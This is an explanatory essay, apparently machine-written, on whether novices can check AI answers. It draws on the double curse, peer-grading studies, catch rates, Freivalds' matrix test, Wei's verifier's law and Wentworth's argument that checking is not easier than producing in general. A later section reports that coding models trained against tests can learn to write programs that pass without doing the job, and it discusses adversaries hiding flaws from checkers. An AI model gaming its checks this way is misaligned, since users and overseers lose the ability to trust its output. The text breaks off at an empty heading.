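# When checking an AI's answer is easier than producing it, and what that means for novices

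## The double curse, and what checking an answer involves

The double curse is a claim from psychology that people who lack a skill get answers wrong and, for the same reason, fail to notice wrong answers, whether their own or somebody else's. A student who does not know the rules of grammar, for example, writes ungrammatical sentences and does not notice them when reading. The claim is newly relevant because AI assistants write answers for people who could not have written them. The person deciding whether to rely on such an answer is often a novice, meaning someone who could not produce a good answer to that question without help, however able they are elsewhere, so a heart surgeon can be a novice at boiler repair.

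Suppose a bakery owner who has never studied programming or law asks an AI assistant for a short program to rename four hundred photographs by the date she took them. She runs it on a copy of the folder and compares a dozen names with the pictures, which takes a few minutes and no programming. The next day she asks the same assistant whether her lease lets the landlord charge her for a new roof. It answers no, in four clear paragraphs. She can follow them and they sound reasonable, but whether they are right depends on how courts read the word "repair" in a lease, which she doesn't know. She could check by paying a lawyer, or by refusing to pay for the roof and seeing what happens.

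The program came with an easy check, a test that takes much less time and knowledge than producing the answer, but the legal advice did not. What novices can safely use AI for depends largely on how much of what they ask resembles the photographs case rather than the lease case.

### Two experiments on telling right from wrong

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning argued that the skills that make a person competent in a field are "often the very same skills necessary to evaluate competence in that domain". They called this the "dual burden"; Dunning and his collaborators later called it the double curse. The paper is best known for finding that students who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic (around the 12th percentile) placed themselves on average around the 62nd. That finding is about how people rate themselves. Two of the experiments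 also bear on whether people can judge work already in front of them, which is more relevant to someone checking an AI's answer.

In the first of them, 84 undergraduates took a grammar test of twenty questions. Each question showed a sentence with a part underlined, and the student decided whether to keep that part or replace it with one of four rewordings. Four to six weeks later, Kruger and Dunning invited back the 17 students from the bottom quarter and the 19 from the top, gave each of them five tests that other students had completed, and asked how many questions each test-taker had got right. They then correlated each grader's five marks with the five true scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the marks rose and fell exactly in step with the true scores, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. The correlation averaged .37 for the weak students and .66 for the strong ones.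 The weak graders were off by a total of 17.4 questions over the five tests, or about three and a half per test, and the strong graders by 9.2, or just under two per test.

The gap runs in the direction the double curse predicts, though the weak graders were some way above zero. The evidence is thin, because it rests on 36 people and the difference in correlations is barely statistically significant (*t* = 2.09, where the threshold is about 2.03). The study is also poorly suited to comparing producing with checking, because answering a multiple-choice grammar question already means recognising the correct wording among five options. The students in the bottom quarter did badly at this, and then did badly at recognising correct wording on other people's papers. To separate the two skills, an experimenter would need people to write something from scratch and then judge what others had written.

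The second experiment has a stronger design because Kruger and Dunning changed people's skill and watched what happened to their checking. They gave 140 students ten versions of a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. In one example, four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. To test the rule, you have to turn over A and 4. The 37 students in the bottom quarter solved 0.3 of the ten puzzles on average and believed they had solved 5.5. Half of all the students, picked at random, then spent about ten minutes reading a packet on how to test such rules, while the other half spent the same time on an unrelated task. Everyone then went back through their own answers and marked each as right or wrong.

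Bottom-quarter students who had read the packet correctly identified 9.3 of their ten answers as right or wrong. Those who had not read it managed 3.5, worse than tossing a coin. Presumably the misreading that led them to a wrong card also made that card look right when they checked it. Students who had read the packet lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0, while those who had not raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

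Because the lesson was assigned at random, it is fair to say that it caused the better checking. But the packet taught people how to solve the puzzle, so they gained both skills together, and the experiment cannot show whether a person could learn the checking alone. Kruger and Dunning saw the paradox that they had made people recognise their incompetence by making them competent. The 9.3 also needs some care, because nearly all the answers these students were marking were wrong. A student who came away thinking only "I must have got all of these wrong" would have scored about 9.7. The result shows that the students had learned to spot wrong answers, but it is very weak evidence about whether they could recognise a right one.

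### Where Kruger and Dunning expected the curse to stop

Kruger and Dunning expected the dual burden in fields where knowing the subject is what makes a person good at it, such as grammar and logic, but not in every field. In some fields, competence also takes something besides knowledge. Many basketball coaches, for example, understand the game's strategy and technique thoroughly but could never dunk a ball. Similarly, art appraisers judge calligraphy that their own hands are not steady enough to produce.

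They added that people overrate themselves only if they know enough to come up with an answer that seems plausible to them. Most people are well aware that they cannot translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine. Someone who knows that she has no Slovenian will not offer her own translation, but knowing this does not help her judge whether an AI's translation is right. It can lead her to ask someone who speaks the language.

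In a footnote, the two psychologists explain that by "incompetent" they mean less competent than one's peers in a particular field, as a matter of degree. Their weakest grammarians were Cornell undergraduates who got 9.2 questions out of 20 right on average. Many novices know much less than that about what they ask an AI.

The baker's lease question is like grammar, because answering it and checking the answer require the same knowledge of how courts read repair clauses. She can check the AI's work on her photographs because the result shows up in her own pictures, which she knows well. This differs from the coach's case, because a coach knows as much about the game as the player and lacks only the physical ability, whereas the baker knows far less about programming than the AI does. Kruger and Dunning's exceptions do not include cases like her photographs, but most of the hope for novices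 lies in such cases.

### The dispute over the statistics

The best-known objection to the Dunning–Kruger effect, as the self-rating pattern is now called, is regression to the mean. When two measurements agree only imperfectly, people who are extreme on one will on average be less extreme on the other. Low scorers will then seem to overrate themselves even if their insight into their own skill is no worse than anyone else's. Krueger and Mueller (not the Kruger of Dunning–Kruger) made this objection and added that most people think they are better than average. In *Is the Dunning-Kruger Effect real?*, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) found by simulation that a couple of simple assumptions usually reproduce the pattern. One is that people guess their skill is closer to average than it is.

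All this concerns how people rate themselves. The comparison in the grading experiment didn't use self-ratings. Kruger and Dunning compared the marks that students gave to other people's papers with the true scores of those papers. If luck had put some students in the wrong quarter on the first test, that would tend to shrink the gap between the groups. The weakness of the grading study is that it was small.

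One study from this dispute estimates how well people check their own answers. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, repeated the grammar and logic tests online with 3,515 and 3,543 people, and compared two mathematical models of how people estimate their own scores. In one model, everyone is equally good at telling whether each of their answers is right, while in the other, low scorers are worse at it. The second model fitted better on both tests, but the gap it implies is modest. In grammar, the chance of misjudging one of your own answers falls from 45% for someone with no marks to 35% for someone with full marks, and in logic it falls from 50% to 35%. These rates are rough, because Jansen and colleagues inferred them from people's guesses at their total scores, without asking about each answer.

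### Later evidence on judging other people's work

Online courses produce much more data on how learners judge each other than laboratory studies do. In *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (2013), Piech, Do and colleagues analysed 63,199 marks that 7,240 students gave to one another's web-design assignments in two runs of a Stanford course on Coursera. For each assignment, students had to assess a practice submission correctly before marking five others against a written rubric.

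Students who did better on the assignments were somewhat more reliable graders, except that the very best were a little less accurate than those just below them. The weakest students noticed excellent work but marked it too high, and the best students marked the worst work too low. Piech and colleagues built a model to correct the marks, and including each grader's own grade improved it only slightly. It missed the reference score by 5.40 percentage points without that grade and by 5.30 with it. The course's existing method missed by 7.95, and most of the improvement over it came from adjusting for how generous or harsh each grader was.

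That link between producing and checking is much weaker than the double curse would suggest, but the comparison is loose. The graders had a rubric and some practice, so someone with expertise had already told them what to look for. The reference score was also built from the marks students gave, so a mistake that most of the class shared would not show up. In an earlier estimate from the same course, 43% of submissions received peer grades more than ten percentage points away from the staff grade.

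People who design peer grading have differed on whether those who produce good work are also good at checking it. *Improving essay peer grading accuracy in MOOCs using personalized weights* (2024) describes a scheme called PeerRank, which gives more weight to graders who receive good grades themselves, on the assumption that they are also better checkers. In calibrated peer review, the approach behind the Coursera course, students mark examples that an instructor has already marked, and their grades are weighted by how closely they match the instructor's. This measures checking skill directly but makes more work for everyone.

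Evidence from outside the classroom is more discouraging. In *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Dunning (2011) reviews a study in which first-year nursing students dressed a wound and then watched a video of it with an instructor. The students saw about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, and the instructors saw more than six. The students caught 92% of the errors with gloves, 24% of those with cleaning solutions and 15% of those with swabs. In another study, Dunning and a colleague asked psychology graduate students to criticise the methods of four studies, in which they had deliberately included varying numbers of flaws. The number of flaws the students missed was unrelated to how well they thought they had done, and they lowered their opinion of their own skill only after hearing what they had overlooked.

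People who have no way to test an answer tend to rely on whether it feels right. Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, examined that feeling in 16 experiments with two-choice questions. People were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones on questions that most people get right, but the reverse was true on questions that most people get wrong.

### Catch rate, false alarm rate and coverage

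Two numbers help compare checks as different as looking through a folder of photographs and having a gut feeling about a lease. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that a check rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. A good check has a high catch rate and a low false alarm rate. Neither rate means much without the other, since a person can catch every wrong answer by rejecting all answers.

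Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time, and a novice puts 1,000 of its answers through a check that catches 80% of wrong answers and has a false alarm rate of 5%. Of the 100 wrong answers she throws out 80 and keeps 20. Of the 900 right answers she throws out 45 and keeps 855. She has now accepted 875 answers, 20 of them wrong, which is about 2.3%. In general, if *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of wrong answers among those she accepts is

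*w*(1 − *c*) / [*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)]

If *c* and *f* are equal, the expression reduces to *w*. A novice who rejects half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones ends up with 500 answers, 50 of them wrong. Being very strict has left her with fewer answers to use, and the error rate is still 10%.

| Catch rate | False alarm rate | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
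| No check | No check | 10% |
| 80% | 5% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 50% | 4.3% |
| One third | 5% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 30% | 50% | 13.5% |

The row with a catch rate of one third is based on the logic puzzles. The untrained students in the bottom quarter judged 3.5 of their ten answers correctly when almost all ten were wrong, so they caught about a third of their errors; with the lesson they caught more than nine in ten. Their false alarm rate is unknown because they had hardly any right answers to reject, so the 5% is an assumption. The last row shows a check that rejects right answers more often than wrong ones, and using it is worse than accepting everything. If Koriat's result carries over to someone else's answers, trusting one's own confidence on a question that most people get wrong would be such a check.

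Coverage is the share of what matters about an answer that a check tests. It affects the catch rate because a check misses any errors outside its coverage. If a check catches 80% of the errors within its coverage, but only half of the AI's errors fall there, it catches 40% of them overall. With a false alarm rate of 5%, 6.6% of the accepted answers are then wrong, nearly three times the 2.3% above. The nursing students were good at checking gloves but missed most of what happened with the swabs, and nothing in the video would have shown them that they needed to look at the swabs.

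The baker has a milder form of the same difficulty when she looks through her folder. She can see whether the names match the dates, but not whether the program also stripped out the record of place and camera settings that many image files carry. She wouldn't think to check for that record unless she knew it existed.

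## The case that checking is easier than producing

Checking a single answer can be easier than finding it, which often means trying many possibilities. This is the main reason to think that a novice can get more out of an AI than the double curse suggests, since the AI does the searching and she only has to check the result. The argument is easiest to examine in computing, where the work each task takes can be counted.

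### Factors, seating plans and matrices

The number 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. The simplest way to find them is to try dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, which fails 22 times before 83 divides it exactly. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. A mathematician might notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7² and get (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) at once, but checking doesn't require noticing this. The gap grows quickly with the size of the number. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a feasible time.

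Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Suppose a couple want to know whether they can seat 200 wedding guests at ten tables so that nobody shares a table with someone they have fallen out with. If the answer is yes, the evidence is a seating plan, which anyone with a list of the feuds can check in an evening. Finding the plan can be far harder, because in the worst cases the time taken by every known method grows exponentially with the number of guests. Most computer scientists believe that some NP questions can't be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it.

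The definition of NP guarantees quickly checkable evidence only when the answer is "yes". If a program reports that no seating plan exists, the couple may have no comparable evidence to check. A novice is therefore better placed to check something an AI has found than its claim that no such thing exists. NP also includes only questions whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly, so its existence doesn't show how common such questions are.

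Checking an answer can seem to take as much work as producing it until someone finds a better check. Multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns by the school method takes a billion multiplications, and so does checking the result by repeating the work. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that takes about three million. To test whether C is the product of matrices A and B, the checker tosses a coin 1,000 times to make a random column of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by that column and A by the result, then multiplies C by the same random column. If C is the true product, the two final columns must agree.

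For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose C has 51 in place of 50. If both coins give 1, multiplying the vector of tosses by B and then A gives (41, 93), while multiplying it by C gives (41, 94), so the check finds the error. If the coins give 1 and 0, both calculations give (19, 43) and the check misses it. The check finds the error for two of the four possible pairs of tosses.

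Each run of the test misses a wrong product at most half the time, however large the matrices. If C is wrong, at least one of its entries, which could be anywhere in the matrix, differs from the true product. Suppose the checker has tossed every coin except the one for that entry's column. Changing the last coin from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch in that entry's row, so the two sides can agree for at most one of the coin's two results. Ten runs with fresh coins therefore miss a wrong product at most once in 1,024 times. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, those ten runs take thirty million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute the product by the standard method. The test never rejects a correct product, and it works even if whoever produced C was trying to cheat, provided they could not foresee the tosses.

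### Wei's asymmetry of verification

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei made a similar comparison for everyday tasks in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His examples fall into three groups.

| Checking compared with producing | Wei's examples |
|---|---|
| Much easier | Sudoku and crossword puzzles; a website like Instagram; facts that take hundreds of web pages to track down |
| About as hard | The sum of two 900-digit numbers; some data-processing programs |
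| Harder | Every statement in an essay; whether a new diet is healthy |

The diet example, "Eat only bison and broccoli", takes seconds to propose and years to test. The Instagram example overstates how easy checking is. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether the site works. A layperson can post a photograph and see it appear, but cannot see whether the site stores passwords safely.

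Preparation can also make a task easier to check. A hard competition math problem is trivial to check with an answer key. Checking a program by reading it is tedious, but anyone can check it by running it on a good set of test cases, which are inputs with known correct outputs. Wei notes that preparation sometimes helps only partly. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players would settle many answers, but someone would still have to look up the obscure ones.

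Whoever writes the answer key or the tests usually needs the knowledge that the novice lacks. Kim's *rethinking verifiability* separates problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with tests included, from problems that people can check only with privileged information, such as the answer to a competition problem. A company training an AI can buy or write a million questions with answer keys, but the baker who asks about her lease has a new question with no key.

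Wei is mainly interested in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. The model can't learn without those scores, so Wei proposes in his "verifier's law" that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. He lists five properties that matter: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score tracks real quality closely, and it can rank solutions by how good they are. One of his examples is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best ones. One problem it worked on, finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a fixed size, has all five properties.

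Wei supports the law by noting that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. He adds that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The benchmark record therefore includes few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. Wei also offers no measurement, so "proportional" is a figure of speech. The mechanism is still plausible, because a training method that depends on scores should work best where scores are accurate and easy to get.

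Wei does not discuss novices, so the following is an inference. If he is right, an AI's mistakes will become rarest on the questions where a novice could most easily catch them, and will persist where she cannot. Suppose an AI is wrong on 2% of questions that are easy to check and on 20% of those that aren't. If the check catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones, about 0.4% of the answers she accepts on the first kind of question will be wrong, compared with 20% on the second. The check widens the gap in error rates from a factor of ten to nearly fifty. These numbers are invented, but the pattern would hold whenever the AI is better at the checkable questions.

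Some questions fall in between, because developers have the answer key and can check the AI's answers but a novice can't. Standard questions about drug interactions are an example. Verifier's law implies that AI should become good at these too, and the novice then benefits without checking anything. She would rely on the AI's record on similar questions, which works only if she can find that record and tell which questions are similar.

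### Recognising an answer that somebody else found

A computer running Freivalds' test follows a fixed procedure, but a person checking an answer usually has to follow someone's reasons for it. Psychologists have studied when people can do this without having found the answer themselves. Much of the evidence comes from groups, because when one member is right and the others are wrong, the group has to decide which answer to accept.

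Laughlin and Ellis (1986) proposed that groups do well at problems with high demonstrability, meaning that someone who has the right answer can show the others that it is right. They listed four conditions for demonstrability. The group must agree on a system for solving the problem, such as algebra, and must have enough information to solve it. Members who are wrong must know enough about the system to recognise a right answer when someone proposes it. Members who are right must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it. If one member works out that a circle of radius 5 has an area of about 78.5, another who didn't know how to begin can still follow the multiplication. A jury choosing the best painting in a show is at the other extreme, because it has no correct answer to demonstrate.

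The condition on members who are wrong gives novices most of their reason for hope, because it requires those members to know something, but less than they would need to find the answer. If recognising the answer always took the same knowledge as finding it, no group could meet the condition, because every member able to recognise the answer would already have found it.

The best-known demonstration uses the Wason selection task, the four-card puzzle from Kruger and Dunning's logic experiment. Moshman and Geil (1998) gave it to students working alone and to groups of five or six. It was solved by 9% of the individuals and 75% of the groups. Later experiments found smaller but still large gains. The success rate was 9% alone and 50% in groups in Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), and 20% and 63% in Mercier and colleagues (2016).

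Recognising a right answer cannot explain all of Moshman and Geil's result. If 9% of people can solve the puzzle alone, only about 40% of groups of five or six will contain someone who can. Even if that person always persuaded the rest, far fewer than 75% of groups would have solved it. The other successful groups must have produced the answer by reasoning together.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), came closer to testing recognition on its own. In their first experiment, 42 students in Paris solved three problems that tempt people into a wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. After each problem, the student read a short argument from an earlier participant, with no indication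 of how confident that person had been. Students who were wrong adopted the right answer in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument for it. Students who were right kept their answer in all 35 cases where they read an argument for the wrong one.

The second figure is less encouraging for novices than it looks, because those students had already solved the problem. Two follow-up experiments by Trouche and colleagues give a better idea of how people treat arguments for an answer they have not found. Both used a puzzle in which Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. In one version, participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her, but most people say it cannot be determined. In the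 other version, participants had to say whether a married person is looking at another married person, which really can't be determined. Participants in both versions read the same two arguments, one for "yes" and one for "cannot be determined".

The argument for "yes" was sound in the first version and unsound in the second. Of those who had begun with "cannot be determined", 21 of 50 (42%) switched to "yes" when the argument was sound, and 1 of 26 (4%) switched when it was unsound. If an AI's answers were wrong one time in ten and a novice checked them this well, only about 1% of the answers she accepted would be wrong, but she would reject more than half of the right ones. The samples are small, and everyone in this comparison started with an opinion against the argument. A novice who asks an AI because she has no opinion would have less reason to resist a bad argument.

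In a third experiment, students in Neuchâtel first answered the question about Paul and Linda alone, and 19 of 87 got it right for the right reason. They then discussed it in 22 groups of three to five. Eleven groups contained at least one student who had solved it, and all eleven settled on the right answer, even the five where one student faced a group that agreed on the wrong one. Of the eleven groups without a solver, three found the answer. So most of the groups that got the right answer did so by recognising one that a member had already found. Confidence doesn't explain this, since in four of the eleven groups with a solver the most confident member had not been right. Afterwards 39% of the students solved two new problems of the same type on their own, up from 22% on the first, so some of them had learned to produce the answer by checking somebody else's.

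Recognition works less well in harder cases. Trouche and colleagues also tested French ten-year-olds on three arithmetic problems. On one, about a stamp collector who buys and sells, only 8 of the 13 groups that included a child who had solved it agreed on the right answer, and confident children with the wrong answer often won the argument. In an experiment by Levin and Druyan (1993), discussion left children with more wrong answers than before. That problem required distinguishing ordinary speed from angular speed (how fast something turns), which the 13-year-olds had presumably never learned to do. In Laughlin and Ellis's terms, the members who were wrong did not know enough about the system to recognise the right answer.

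People may also find it easier to reject a wrong answer than to confirm a right one. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with sets of four people working separately to find hidden rules from examples. The groups did as well as the second-best of the four individuals at finding the correct rule, and as well as the best at rejecting rules that the examples ruled out. One counterexample is enough to eliminate a rule, but several wrong rules can fit every example seen so far. A novice may be able to reject an AI's answer because of one obvious failure, yet be unable to tell whether an answer with no such failure is right.

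### Judging the expert by results

In all these experiments, people could at least read the reasons. A novice often can't follow them and then has to judge the source. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson who hears two experts disagree could have good grounds for believing one of them. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and track records. Laypeople have trouble using the arguments directly because they contain many statements that only experts can assess. Goldman calls these statements esoteric, and calls statements that a layperson can assess exoteric.

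Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence a novice has. He argues that a novice can judge them without already knowing the answers, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time (an "esoteric" statement) can later become one that anyone can check (an "exoteric" one). In 2000, ordinary people could not tell whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Someone who makes many predictions of this kind and keeps being right must have some special knowledge, so the novice can reasonably trust her on questions that nobody can check by looking.

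Judging an AI by its earlier answers checks the source rather than the new answer, and it helps only to the extent that the new question resembles the earlier ones. A baker can see that the AI renamed her photographs correctly, but that gives her little reason to trust it about her lease.

Goldman is more cautious about counting how many experts agree. If a guru's disciples repeat whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence that he is right. Goldman uses probability theory to show that the same can hold for people who don't defer completely. Suppose a second expert would agree with the first expert 80% of the time, whether the first is right or wrong. His agreement is then no evidence that the first is right. It counts as evidence only to the extent that he would be more likely to object to a false claim than to a true one.

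Neil Levy replies in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024) that a novice needs expertise to apply Goldman's criteria. The expert who debates more smoothly may just be better at debating. Agreement among experts is evidence only if they are independent enough, but scientists routinely rely on each other, and it takes knowledge of a field to tell healthy reliance from herding. Levy compares novices who settle such matters for themselves to "epistemic trespassers", the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's term for experts who make confident judgements outside their own fields.

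He accepts that track records are useful in simple cases, such as choosing between two mechanics, one of whom has a better repair record. But if a mechanic replaces your brake pads and the new ones work well, you have learned that he can fit brake pads, not whether the old ones needed replacing. To find out whether he replaces too many, you would have to compare how often he and other mechanics replace pads for customers who drive in similar conditions. The baker could draw the wrong conclusion from results in the same way. If she refuses to pay for the roof and the landlord drops the matter, the AI may have read the lease correctly, or the landlord may have decided that a lawsuit was not worth the money.

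In some fields, even experts cannot agree on what the results were. Levy's example is the dispute over COVID lockdowns, which depended partly on how much harm an economic slowdown does. Researchers still disagree about how the 2008 recession affected mortality. By one estimate, there were at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, while other researchers find that overall death rates tend to fall in a recession.

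Levy is mainly concerned with lasting disputes. He observes that when a record is easy to read, people have usually read it already and settled the dispute, so the hard cases remain. His point doesn't apply to Goldman's eclipse example, or to the many dull questions that nobody argues about. In a footnote, Levy also grants that deciding between rival answers arguably takes less expertise than answering from scratch, because the person deciding can build on whatever the rivals agree about. A novice with a single AI answer lacks that help. She could get some of it by also asking for the best case against the answer, but she would then have to judge between two arguments that may come from the same source.

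## The case that judging takes the same knowledge as answering

A completed Sudoku grid, a seating plan and a number's prime factors are all easy to check, and much of the belief that checking is easier than producing rests on examples like these. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), thinks they mislead. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he argues that the intuition comes from thinking about problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. In his view, these problems show only that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy.

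One reader replied that this understates the significance of NP. The definition doesn't require any NP problem to be hard to solve, so if some are, as most computer scientists believe, the difference between producing and checking an answer is real and doesn't just follow from the definition.

### A program that stops

Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. This is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do. Checking whether someone else's program halts can be much harder. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program, and nobody knows the answer even for some short ones. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards, try to write each as the sum of two primes, and stop at the first number for which this is impossible. It halts only if Goldbach's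 conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to settle that conjecture since 1742.

Several readers thought the comparison was unfair because the producer can choose any program, while the checker has to check whatever program they are given. A program that prints "hello" is as easy to check as it is to write. One reader suggested producing a number with exactly two prime factors as a better example. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to get 8,051, but someone given only 8,051 has to factorise it to know that it qualifies.

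In that example, though, the checking is hard only because the producer didn't share 83 and 97. If she does, the checker only has to multiply them and check that both are prime. Likewise, a program can come with a proof that it halts. An AI can also give its reasons along with its answer, which makes the answer easy to check for a novice who can follow them.

If a question has only one right answer, an expert can check an answer by working it out again and comparing, so checking never takes her much more work than answering. A novice can't check this way. When many different answers would be right, as with a program or a business plan, redoing the work doesn't help even the expert much, because a different answer doesn't show that the original was wrong.

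### Claims about every case

In the comments, Wentworth said his example is hard because a checker for halting has to work for any input. The same difficulty arises whenever an answer makes a claim about every case.

Suppose an AI tells a novice that the formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number *n*. She tries every value from 0 to 39, looks up the forty results in a table of primes, and finds them all there. But the claim is false, because at *n* = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

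Someone comfortable with algebra could have found this without testing any numbers. Since *n*² + *n* equals *n* × (*n* + 1), the formula at 40 is 40 × 41 + 41, or 41 × 41. The check is very easy for a person who thinks of rewriting the formula, but people who would think of that already know something about how such formulas behave.

The novice could have done better without algebra by choosing her test values at random. Of the hundred values from *n* = 0 to 99, the formula gives a prime for 86 and fails for 14 (at *n* = 89, for instance, it gives 8,051). Ten random picks would miss all fourteen failures about one time in five. Freivalds' matrix test is more reliable, because for any wrong product, at least half of the possible coin-toss outcomes expose the error. There is no such guarantee for claims in general, and some false claims fail in only one case out of billions.

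The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra similarly observed that tests can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. *Testing v. informal reasoning*, a blog post that quotes him, disputes the conclusion people often draw from this, that reasoning informally about a program matters more than testing it. The objection has some force for novices, because a test can surprise someone who has no idea how the program works, whereas reasoning about the program requires understanding it.

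Many everyday answers are implicitly claims about every case. "You don't have to pay for the roof" means that no clause in the baker's lease, and no rule of law outside it, makes her pay. She could refute it by finding one clause that does, but to confirm it she would have to know every clause and rule that might. The same is true of "these two medicines are safe together" and "this program won't damage your files".

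Engineers sometimes avoid the problem by restricting what they accept. Another reader of Wentworth's post gave the example of websites that let users post comments. It is hard to tell whether code in HTML, the language of web pages, is harmless or malicious, so most sites accept only a simpler notation for things like bold text and links, which leaves much less room for harmful code. This works because someone who understands HTML chose the notation. A novice would need such a person's help to know which restricted form of answer to ask for.

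### Someone working to fool the checker

In Wentworth's other hard case, the person answering wants a wrong answer to pass. A programmer who plants a flaw in a long program only has to hide it in one place, but the checker has to search the whole program.

Something similar can happen without anyone intending to deceive. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on training AI systems to write code, argues that every automatic check is only a proxy for what people want and that training widens the gap between the two. Training that rewards a model whenever its program passes the tests also rewards programs that pass without doing the job, and over many rounds the model can learn to write those. Wei may be right that AI will become best at whatever is easiest to check, but the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones the check cannot detect.

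One commenter defended the everyday intuition that checking is easier than producing. People find it easier to review a paper than to write one, often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and can tell that a program is useful without being able to write it. The commenter compared the halting example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A customer who receives a pile 6.0000001 inches tall would need very precise instruments to check it, but she can just ask for a taller one. Similarly, a person who asked for a program that halts can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt.

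Wentworth replied that this fails against an adversary, who will look for wrong answers that seem obviously fine. He added that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. The commenter answered that nobody would be competent to write papers either if errors carried that penalty, and that delegating work to an AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

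The commenter is right that the two tasks should face the same standard, but a meaningful chance of being caught does more to prevent fraud than to prevent mistakes. Someone who expects a 30% chance of being caught may decide not to commit fraud. An AI that is honestly mistaken about a lease can't be deterred, so a check that catches 30% of its errors lets the other 70% through. Those missed errors matter little when the AI is renaming copies of photographs, but a great deal when it is giving the dose of a medicine.

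A novice who sends back anything that is hard to check will reject more correct answers than the commenter, who evidently knows a lot about programs. Many correct programs are obviously correct to an experienced programmer, but few are to the baker. If she refused every legal answer that wasn't obviously correct to her, she would never accept a wrong one, but she would also refuse nearly every right one, and she still wouldn't know whether to pay for the roof.

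### When somebody points out the flaw

The commenter also argued that a flaw can be very hard to find but easy to confirm once somebody points it out. This is the hope behind AI critics, systems that look for mistakes in another AI's work. The commenter had looked at entries to a contest for "underhanded" code, in which programmers compete to write innocent-looking programs that secretly do something harmful, and thought a layperson could recognise the trick fairly quickly once shown it. If someone can't follow the explanation, the person who found the flaw can prove it is real by breaking into the system. The commenter challenged Wentworth to produce software with a flaw that is really hard to confirm.

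Wentworth answered that even if such examples were common, people would mostly fail to notice them, because they are hard to recognize. So the lack of known examples is only weak evidence that they are rare. He offered jury trials as indirect evidence. If juries are as unreliable as their reputation suggests, there must be cases where one lawyer correctly points out a flaw in the other's argument and an ordinary person can't tell that the criticism is right.

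Another reader objected that juries could go wrong for other reasons, such as the court explaining the rules badly or jurors ignoring them. Wentworth's inference requires juries to be unreliable given the arguments they heard, and he presented no evidence of that. The commenter replied to the rest of his answer that difficulty comes in degrees. Researchers can look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, in fields where a demonstration eventually settles the matter, and don't need to find one that is impossible to recognise.

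The commenter has the better argument about software, because a successful break-in convinces everybody. Most legal and medical questions can't be settled by a demonstration like that. If a second AI told the baker that the first had misread "repair", she would have no way to demonstrate which reading was right. Even in puzzles that need no special knowledge, seeing the right reasoning often doesn't convince people, as the experiment on Paul and Linda found.

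Confirming individual flaws also doesn't answer Wentworth's point about "every case." One reader described a loop in which an AI names a problem, a person fixes it, and the AI names another. The person can check each step, but when the AI stops finding problems, she has to trust its search to conclude that none are left.

### Not knowing what to look for

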